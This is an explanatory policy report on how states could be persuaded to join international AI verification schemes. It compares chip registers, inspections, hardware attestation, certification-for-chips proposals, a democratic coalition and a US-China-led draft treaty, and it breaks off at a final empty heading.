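# Security guarantees and market access as incentives for allies to join AI verification

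## What AI verification would ask of allies, and what they could be offered

AI verification means using inspections, records, tests or devices built into chips to check that a state or company keeps agreed rules on AI. Most work on it focuses on the United States and China, because companies there build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. But the supply chain runs through many other places. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the chips, Korean companies make much of the memory, and data centres go up wherever there is enough electricity. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would leave the parts of the supply chain in other places unchecked.

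Partners are the other states that negotiators would ask to accept checks. Several are middle powers, such as Japan, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which have economic or technical weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Writers disagree on how to bring partners in. Some would build an alliance of democracies that shares chips and defence, and some would sell chips only to states with certified oversight. Others want middle powers to set their own terms, or favour a body open to every state. Each approach is a bargain of some kind, and how much partners would give up depends on what the checks involve.

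### What partners would have to accept

Nearly all the schemes count compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that states can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say a state has to show both that its declared uses of compute followed the rules and that it has no large undeclared ones. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which would leave out most universities and companies. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

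In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements. They studied only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would probably worry a partner government most.

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check such a register. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none is removed unnoticed. States could start doing this at once. Alternatively, a chip can answer signals from servers at known places around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay in its answer shows the greatest distance it could be from each server. This remote method needs newly made chips, or a second processor beside the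 old ones. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another machine can then answer in its place.

A register costs little money and doesn't restrict what a country can build, but it would reduce secrecy. A complete list of a country's AI chips would show where its armed forces and intelligence services keep theirs, which could help a saboteur. Remote checks reduce this problem because they may reveal only a chip's general location. There are large gaps in what is now known about who owns these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, some of them presumably in partner states.

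Inspectors can check what a data centre's chips have been doing as well as count them. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and shows that too little capacity is left over for a violation. For example, a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If permitted work accounts for 7 million of them, the remaining 0.2 million are too few for a forbidden training run that would need 3 million. To test the log, inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart concede would be difficult. Six of the eight proposals also include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they suspect.

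Verification would mainly require partners to give up some secrecy and sovereignty. Foreign officials would gain a right of entry, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that nobody can guarantee what a human inspector will remember and pass on. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that intrusive checks may be politically unacceptable to major powers, above all at sensitive sites, though it finds some precedent in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Even partners with modest data centres may face such checks, because developers can spread one training run over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors might have to watch facilities with as few as 5,000 chips.

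Hardware attestation would replace some of the visiting inspectors with devices. A chip, or a device attached to it, produces a signed record of the chip's work, and a verifier compares the record with what the operator declared. Confidential computing, a security feature already in Nvidia's newer chips, does part of this by letting a verifier confirm that an agreed program ran on the right data without seeing the data. Other designs put the device outside the chip, as a tap on the network cables or a meter on the power supply.

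Verification could be expensive for allies. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may have to replace chips whose built-in security is too weak, though they could fit some of the external devices to existing machines. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years. Sovereignty is a harder problem, because the partner has to trust hardware that someone else designed. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined United States or China. Four of the eight proposals also include kill-switches, which would let an outside authority turn chips off. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Without that safeguard, a foreign government could turn off the machines that a partner's hospitals and ministries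 depend on.

Harack proposes a neutral data centre under joint guard to address the secrecy problem. While a state runs its own computations, its hardware generates cryptographic commitments, which are like fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. The state later brings the data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints prove that nobody has swapped it. Software that the parties have agreed on then tests the data and releases only the result. Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard that state secrets require.

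The fourth kind of obligation is testing models. Before a developer trains or releases a frontier model, examiners would measure, for example, how much it helps someone to make a biological weapon. They would also need to be sure that the model they test is the one the developer will deploy. The developer needs to keep the model secret, and the examiners need to keep secret their questions, which may contain dangerous knowledge. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each side kept its data private. The tests might also fail to measure the right thing, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages.

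A test with consequences limits a partner's freedom to build its own AI. In four of the eight proposals, an authority must approve a training run before it starts. One of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and some research outright, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. A country that has no frontier developer and wants none would lose little, but a middle power that hopes to catch up would have to give up that hope, perhaps permanently, while the states ahead of it kept the models they already have.

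Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. A partner that signed early would therefore accept human inspectors first and methods that better protect its secrets later, so it would give up the most secrecy at the start.

### Which partners an agreement needs

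Only a few companies supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies equipment and materials to the same factories. Koopmanschap and Barten rest much of their case on this concentration. They argue that with so few plants in the world, inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments can halt production in the worst case. Six of the eight proposals track production, three send inspectors into the factories, and two would cap output and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. A large part of the cost to suppliers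 would therefore be lost sales. Taiwan has the further difficulty that most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to any treaty it signed as one.

Hosts of data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Norway, offer electricity, land and, in the Emirati case, a great deal of capital. Much of what inspectors would want to see there belongs to foreign tenants, so the host would be exposing its tenants' secrets as well as its own. An agreement needs these hosts because a chip's user can be in a different country from the chip. The US Commerce Department has already faced this problem, and in mid-November 2026 it tightened its controls to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

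The European Union and India matter as markets. Developers everywhere want to sell there, so rules on what companies may sell in those markets also affect developers in other countries. According to the United Nations brief, the European Union already has oversight bodies that audit AI companies and could attach international checks to them. If a big market stayed outside the agreement and bought from any developer, one that moved abroad to escape the rules would still have customers.

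Most other states hold few chips and make none. Their main stake is their exposure to the risks, since an AI-assisted attack or an accident could reach them even though they had no part in building the system. It is less clear that an agreement needs them, and researchers give reasons on both sides. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls which keep compute concentrated reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that more actors will become able to break the rules as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Satellites reliably find only facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), so a smaller site in a country that never joined could go unseen. The list of necessary partners is therefore short today but will probably lengthen, which is a reason to offer exposed states something before an agreement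 urgently needs them to join.

### What the offer can contain

Three things are on the table: security, market access and a share in decisions.

A security guarantee is a commitment by one state to defend another if a third attacks it. A security assurance is a weaker promise, either to help a state under threat (a positive assurance) or not to attack or coerce it (a negative one). Partners have reason to ask for one or the other because, as Baker and colleagues note, one-sided restraint on AI could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage.

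Market access means that a partner can buy chips, cloud computing and AI services from other members, and that its own companies can sell their products to those members. The Emirates and Norway need to buy, because their data centres are useless without chips. The Netherlands and South Korea need to sell, and a promise of American chips would hardly make up for ASML's lost orders. The European Union wants both. Members can also penalise non-parties, the states that have not joined, by refusing to sell them chips or refusing to buy from them. Refusing to sell hurts a non-party only as long as it cannot get good chips elsewhere, and refusing to buy hurts only if the members' markets are large enough for the lost sales to matter.

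A share in decisions can mean a vote on the thresholds, a seat on the body that judges violations, nationals among the inspectors, or access to the findings. Offering it requires the leading states to give up some control, but not to supply chips or soldiers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and a vote gives a partner some protection against that.

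### When a state joins

A simple condition puts the pieces together. Let *B* be the benefit that the other members promise, *q* the probability that they keep the promise, *C* the cost of the obligations, and *O* the outside option, which is what the state can expect if it stays out. The state joins if

*q* × *B* − *C* ≥ *O*.

If, to use invented numbers, the benefit (*B*) is 10, the cost (*C*) is 3 and the outside option (*O*) is 4, the state will sign only if 10*q* − 3 is at least 4. It must therefore think the promise has at least a 70 per cent chance of being kept. If the members then penalise outsiders and lower the outside option to 2, a 50 per cent chance is enough. In general, the lowest acceptable *q* is (*C* + *O*) ÷ *B*, so a lower cost, a worse outside option or a larger benefit can each reduce it by the same amount.

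| Terms | *B* | *C* | *O* | Lowest *q* at which the state joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Penalty on outsiders | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Larger benefit | 14 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Lighter obligations | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Heavier obligations | 10 | 7 | 4 | none (it would have to be 1.1) |

Benefits, penalties and credibility can therefore substitute for one another. A government that its partners distrust can offer larger benefits or threaten larger penalties, and one with a good record can offer less. But as the last row shows, once the cost and the outside option together exceed the benefit, even a perfectly reliable promise is too small.

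The terms are less independent than they appear in the formula. A penalty lowers *O*, but cutting off outsiders also shows that a government is willing to cut others off, which may lead partners to lower their estimate of *q*. The American suspension of foreign access to models in June 2026 gave them some reason to do so. Timing also matters, because a partner that admits inspectors makes its concession at once and cannot take back what they have seen, but receives the chips or protection over many years.

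Verification can also raise *q*, which discussions of its burdens tend to omit. Baker and colleagues think states could check compliance with several rules, including one that obliges a leading state to share its best model. Abu Dhabi could use the same equipment that reassures Washington about a data centre there to confirm that the model it rents is the one Washington promised.

The danger of AI is also a reason for allies to accept verification. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty accepted inspections that might otherwise have seemed expensive or contrary to sovereignty, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes this to their strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But the danger gives some partners more reason to join than others. If the Netherlands refused, the whole agreement might fail, leaving no limits on AI. A small state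 with few chips can expect the others to go ahead without it, and would get most of the added safety without signing. The offer to that state therefore has to consist of things that only members get.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two leading powers, the United States and China, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence", its current term for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words. SCSP, an American think tank, notes in its newsletter, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the November round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would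 share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, the public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A channel for warnings falls short of verification because each government decides for itself what to report. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That also falls short of verification. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to check, even after years of preparation.

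A binding multilateral agreement on AI verification looks distant. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are only proposals.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, British and Chinese scholars on how the United States and China could check each other. The paper turns broad goals into testable claims and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The scholars call for more research and testing, and for work with public authorities and industry, before anyone settles on an arrangement.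 For other countries, IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that those with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together, which they could begin without waiting for a treaty.

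## The case for an alliance of democracies that shares chips and defence

Democracies could begin without China. One view is that they should form a coalition that shares what its members need for AI, withholds it from rivals, and admits other states as they meet its standards. Partners would accept checks in return for the benefits of membership. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out terms for such a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The same month, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made an economic case for a looser coalition.

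### What membership would offer

Amodei thinks AI developers may within a year or two build what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which a government could put to work on strategy, weapons and intelligence at the same time. He compares a state three years behind such a rival to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a middle power that cannot build such systems alone would be badly off outside an alliance, even if nobody penalised it for staying out.

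He proposes that members freely share chips and the machines that make them, and together deny both to adversaries. Members would have compatible safety rules, so companies wouldn't have to meet a different standard in each country. They would also spread the economic benefits, for example by aligning medical approvals so that patients get AI-designed drugs sooner. If AI destroyed many jobs, they would coordinate economic support. In return, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants in the United States, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

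Members would also defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company made available to selected partners in April 2026, suggests how useful this could be. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A state without such a model would have to protect its networks from attackers who might have one.

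Amodei's proposed coalition may not amount to a security guarantee. He lists what members would produce or share, including cyberdefences, drones, classified compute and intelligence, but he names no event that would oblige one member to fight for another. Japan and the Netherlands already have defence treaties with the United States, so the coalition would add AI tools to an existing promise.

The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit less aligned states that were prepared to meet its standards. The first members would need less inducement, because a state that already follows most of the rules gives up little by joining. Each new member enlarges the coalition's market and shrinks the market outside it, which makes joining more attractive to the next candidate. Anthropic expects the process to reinforce itself, since a lead in AI makes the United States and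 its allies more attractive partners, and more partners help extend the lead.

### What Washington and its partners would gain

*The Compute Coalition*, the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries to examine where companies would choose to build: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The owner pays for chips, construction, power, staff and taxes, and earns money from computing time over twelve years. Computing time on an Nvidia GB200 chip starts at about $10 an hour and gets cheaper as newer chips appear. The chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. The model discounts future income by about 6 per cent a year, because investors value later money less, and adds an estimate of what the business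 would be worth at the end.

On these assumptions, the American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life cycle. Delaying its opening by a year costs about $550 million, more than any other setback in the comparison.

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
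| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The discount rate explains most of the first figure. At a rate of 6 per cent, if all the profits arrive a year late, their present value falls by 1 − 1/1.06, or about 5.7 per cent, which is about $570 million on $10 billion. At 3 per cent, the same delay would reduce their value by only about 3 per cent. The model also leaves out the harm to an AI developer of falling behind its competitors while it waits for compute, which could be larger than the loss from delayed profits.

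The ranking of countries depends largely on how quickly projects start running. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, because a typical project takes 22 months to start running in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. Germany ranks last, at 42 months. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

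The ranking is fragile in other ways too. The researchers have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and they assume that a data centre earns the same everywhere. A 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value, while the Emirates lead the United States by only 3.5 per cent, so a small error in estimating demand could change the order. The baseline also excludes the war in the Gulf, where Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In the researchers' scenario of a long war, the Emirates fall to sixth place.

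The model shows why a government should issue permits faster, but it does not test whether a coalition would make anyone richer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues address that question with a separate argument about what each side lacks.

The United States is short of electricity and of public support for data centres. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity in 2024, though the United States, its main allies and India together generate more than China does. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. Building in several countries would spread the burden. Many foreign customers will also need compute nearby, because of privacy laws or because uses such as industrial robots need very fast responses. The Gulf states can't meet all this demand. They produce about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, against 4,300 in the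 United States, and they have close ties to China. Allies can also contribute capital, minerals and chip-making skills, which Washington is already trying to bring together through its Pax Silica initiative. Without an American-led coalition, the researchers warn, middle powers may make arrangements with Beijing or form their own blocs.

A partner that hosts data centres can tax them, regulate them and require their operators to work with local companies. Its armed forces can run models at home, so they are less exposed if a foreign provider cuts off access in a crisis. Most allies have little compute. In 2025 the United States had around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 per cent. A new data centre would not make a partner independent, because a foreign company would usually own it and the models on it would soon be out of date without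 that company's updates.

Hosting data centres gives a partner some leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC, because losing even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would hurt others, if the hosts could credibly take it offline. This leverage could make American promises more reliable. If the United States cut off chips to Finland, American companies with data centres there would lose money and would probably object. But a partner would have to accept the coalition's rules before the data centres were built, when it would not yet have this protection.

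### Which checks this would require

Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models much as they regulate airliners. Independent examiners would test the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse a release. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

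Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay, aimed mainly at the American federal government. The framework covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would report serious incidents within 15 days, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Few companies in partner states are that large, so if the coalition adopted the same thresholds, most of the testing would fall on American companies.

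Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that members should recognise each other's safety tests and agree on common standards for reporting incidents. They also consider giving members better access to chips, on terms negotiated with allies, in exchange for shared standards on matters such as data-centre security.

Partners would have to do more to enforce export controls. If members share chips freely, a smuggler needs to find only one member with weak controls. Anthropic's policy paper cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. To prevent this, a coalition would need to know where its members' chips were and who was renting them, which would require something like the registers and inspections in the treaty proposals.

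Neither proposal includes a chip register or a right to inspect another member's data centres. Amodei and the Carnegie researchers also leave open whether one member would see another's incident reports, and what would happen to a member that let chips leak. Under mutual recognition, every member would also depend on the most careless examiner among them. Someone would have to settle these questions, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a "loose network" with no formal international structure, and Amodei would leave each state "full authority over its own affairs".

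### Whether members would accept checks on themselves

Some American developers have begun to accept outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also thinks development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists the legislation Amodei has since proposed in a second essay, including audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

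The United States may also be able to hold its own companies to real limits and still keep the lead that the coalition depends on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that slowing down might reduce its overall speed only slightly or not at all.

But all these checks apply to companies, and the evaluators would answer to the company or its government. AI verification between states would let a Dutch or Japanese official confirm what an American developer had done. Supporters of the coalition have not proposed that, and mutual defence would make it harder because members would be building more classified compute, which they would least want foreigners to see.

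Export controls are a more direct test, and the United States has not done well on them. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell H200 processors to China, which Amodei called "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Washington has since tightened its rules on data centres abroad, but it made both decisions alone. The Netherlands would have little reason to give up ASML's sales to China if an American company could get permission to sell chips there. A coalition that wanted Dutch cooperation would therefore need a rule that no member, including the United States, can relax the controls without the others' consent.

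### Whether the coalition could later admit China

Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. On the problem of China, his supporters argue that the coalition will grow step by step and that China will have more reason to cooperate once it is clearly behind. Anthropic argues in its policy paper that the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that safety talks would go best from that position. In his September essay, Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps, subject to verification, though he added that the steps need not come strictly in order.

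Amodei's position has changed. In January he thought a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recalls. By December he supported a pause, provided it was verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he rated the chances as "very low" but thought "we should try". He also doubted that such a pause would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and chip controls, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

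Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group would lack legitimacy, and Beijing has already rejected the approach. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay by accusing the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China to cooperate eventually while trying to slow it down with restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends.

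Withholding chips leaves China worse off outside an agreement, but this gives Beijing a reason to sign only if it believes the coalition would supply chips once China complied. Otherwise China does better to develop its own. Anthropic sees little sign that China is catching up in chips, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even if that is right, China could not meet the coalition's terms by changing its AI policy alone. The condition on repression would also require it to change how it governs, which is not necessary for safety inspections.

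China could, however, accept inspections without joining the coalition. IFP recommends that the US use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This work could go ahead while the democracies organise themselves. China would want something in return, and the obvious offer is access to the chips that the coalition withholds. Members would first need to agree which limits and inspections China would have to accept before it could buy any.

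## The case for making chip access depend on certified oversight

Washington could offer every state access to chips in exchange for accepting oversight. Several researchers have proposed making this a general rule. An agreed body would certify that a state's oversight of AI met a common standard, and only certified states could import advanced chips. Unlike Amodei's coalition, such a scheme would not test how a government treats its citizens, so an autocracy could qualify. The proposals differ most over who would issue the certificates, which matters to partners because the issuer could block their chip imports by refusing to certify them.

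### Certifying countries instead of companies

The idea goes back at least to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies. The organisation would set minimum standards, each state would write them into law, and a national regulator would apply them to local developers. The organisation would then judge whether the regulator was doing its job. The UN's civil aviation agency, one of the models for the proposal, similarly audits national aviation authorities and leaves the airlines to them.

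This arrangement would be less intrusive for a partner than treaty inspections. Foreign officials would see how the Dutch or Japanese regulator worked, but they would not need to enter a laboratory or look at a model. States with leading developers have the most secrets to lose, and Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to worry them less than an international inspectorate would. However, other states would have to trust those regulators, and a government that wants its national champion to win has a reason to be lenient. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, because its designers thought military arms control would take longer, so a state could hold a certificate while its armed forces trained models the scheme does not cover.

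Certified states could refuse to sell chips to uncertified states, and could ban imports of any goods whose production relied on AI from an uncertified country. These penalties would hurt different countries. The Emirates would suffer from a chip embargo, while a country that builds few data centres but sells software abroad would worry more about the import ban.

Sanctions usually suffer from free riding because each state wants the others to stop trading with an offender while it continues. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of the certificate. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then lose its own certificate, so members that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to organise a joint refusal. This would probably work better against a small member than against the United States. If the United States licensed chip sales to an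 uncertified buyer, the other members could punish it only by cutting themselves off from Nvidia.

In return for accepting oversight, members would get access to a large market with one set of rules. A poor state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building all the expertise itself. States without frontier developers would have representatives on the board, and the organisation or a sister body would share safe AI technology. A small group of states could start first, which might put pressure on governments holding out in wider talks.

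### Tying certificates to the newest chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives chips a larger role and models its proposal on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts its members' nuclear material exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

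Belfield describes four institutions, which governments could build in stages. National regulators would require developers to report their largest training runs, and later to seek approval for them. An International AI Agency would make the national rules consistent and monitor compliance, at first remotely and eventually by visiting data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow exports of the newest chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The fourth institution would be a joint project in which the United States and its allies trained frontier models with private companies.

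The agency would therefore certify countries, and it could inspect companies and data centres directly. Members would withhold only the newest AI chips, which are valuable but, by the estimate Belfield uses, make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. An uncertified country could therefore still import phones and ordinary computers. Stockpiling AI chips beforehand would help it little, because each generation falls behind within a few years. Tracking the chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

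Members would get a continuing supply of chips, and the agency would have a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as police it. Belfield also expects governments that regulate their own developers to act against any "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. That would give members a reason to refuse some sales even at a cost to their own companies.

In 2024 Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China, partly because of fears about espionage. The chip agreement could still give China a way out of the export controls, since members could relax them for a country that verifiably complied. Belfield concedes that large buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. Critics could also attack the agreement, as they have attacked the NPT, for allowing some states a technology that it denies to others.

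The joint project would be a large reward for allies but might give them little control. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's financial contribution affects how early it gets the aircraft and how much of the technology it receives. The computers would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. Allies could threaten to take their chip-making machines, researchers and electricity to a rival project. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would find that threat hard to carry out because they rely on the United States for defence against China, so a security guarantee that brings them into an agreement can also weaken their bargaining position within it.

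Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) would give the certifying role to existing bodies. Their paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would examine each model during development if its training compute exceeded a set threshold. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. An institute may get close access only to models built in its own country, so the institutes would probably need to accept each other's findings. Regional institutes could serve states that lack the necessary experts.

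Their recommended provisions include no reward for joining or penalty for staying out, but they do compare possible incentives and consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising. They think other states would have a powerful reason to sign if the United States and China both adopted a trade condition like the one from 2023.

Scholefield and colleagues also report a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, which is a problem for any scheme of this kind. Certifying a country's oversight avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can establish that a regulator has competent staff and legal powers without proving anything about a particular model. But a partner that opened its data centres to earn a certificate would learn only that other countries' models had passed tests that might have missed dangers.

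### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a complete agreement. They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, so their draft is far stricter than the other proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

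A partner that signed could keep and use its chips. Companies would still own their data centres, but inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and connect remotely. Existing chatbots could stay in service. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other applications that the agreement's technical body considered safe could get exemptions from the training limits. Members could buy more chips with a presumption of approval. If the agreement worked, they would also be safe from a superintelligence built elsewhere. But most of the offer just allows a country to continue what it already does, so its appeal depends mainly on what would happen to a country that refused.

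Members would normally refuse to sell a non-party AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in modern phones, so a non-party could lose access to far more than AI hardware. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans on a country if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage its data centres or attack them with military force. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to own chips without provoking such a response as a reason to join. Their draft works mainly by lowering *O*, the outside option in the joining condition set out earlier.

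The penalties leave a large gap because a non-party could still rent chips under monitoring in a member's data centre, or use members' models online. The researchers mention that members could block this access too. If they didn't, a non-party could get much of the benefit of membership without allowing inspections at home.

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states or those with special leverage over AI, presumably including the Netherlands. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and each Council member could veto that body's decisions. If a Japanese company wanted to train a medium-sized model, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve in writing. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Any member could ask for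 a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to agree unanimously, so only Council members, including the United States and China, could block inspections of their own sites.

These rules also make the promised benefits less certain. The Council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent, and it would decide on every transfer of chip-making machines, on which ASML's income depends. A partner that disliked the changes could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea could lose much of its chip industry this way. A government would need to be very confident that Washington and Beijing would keep their promises before accepting these terms.

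Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it could act quickly, and they leave its membership open to negotiation. They expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the danger, and think the influence of the two leading powers would bring in most of the reluctant ones. They suggest a special arrangement for chip inspections in Taiwan, similar to the one it has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

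### What else members could receive

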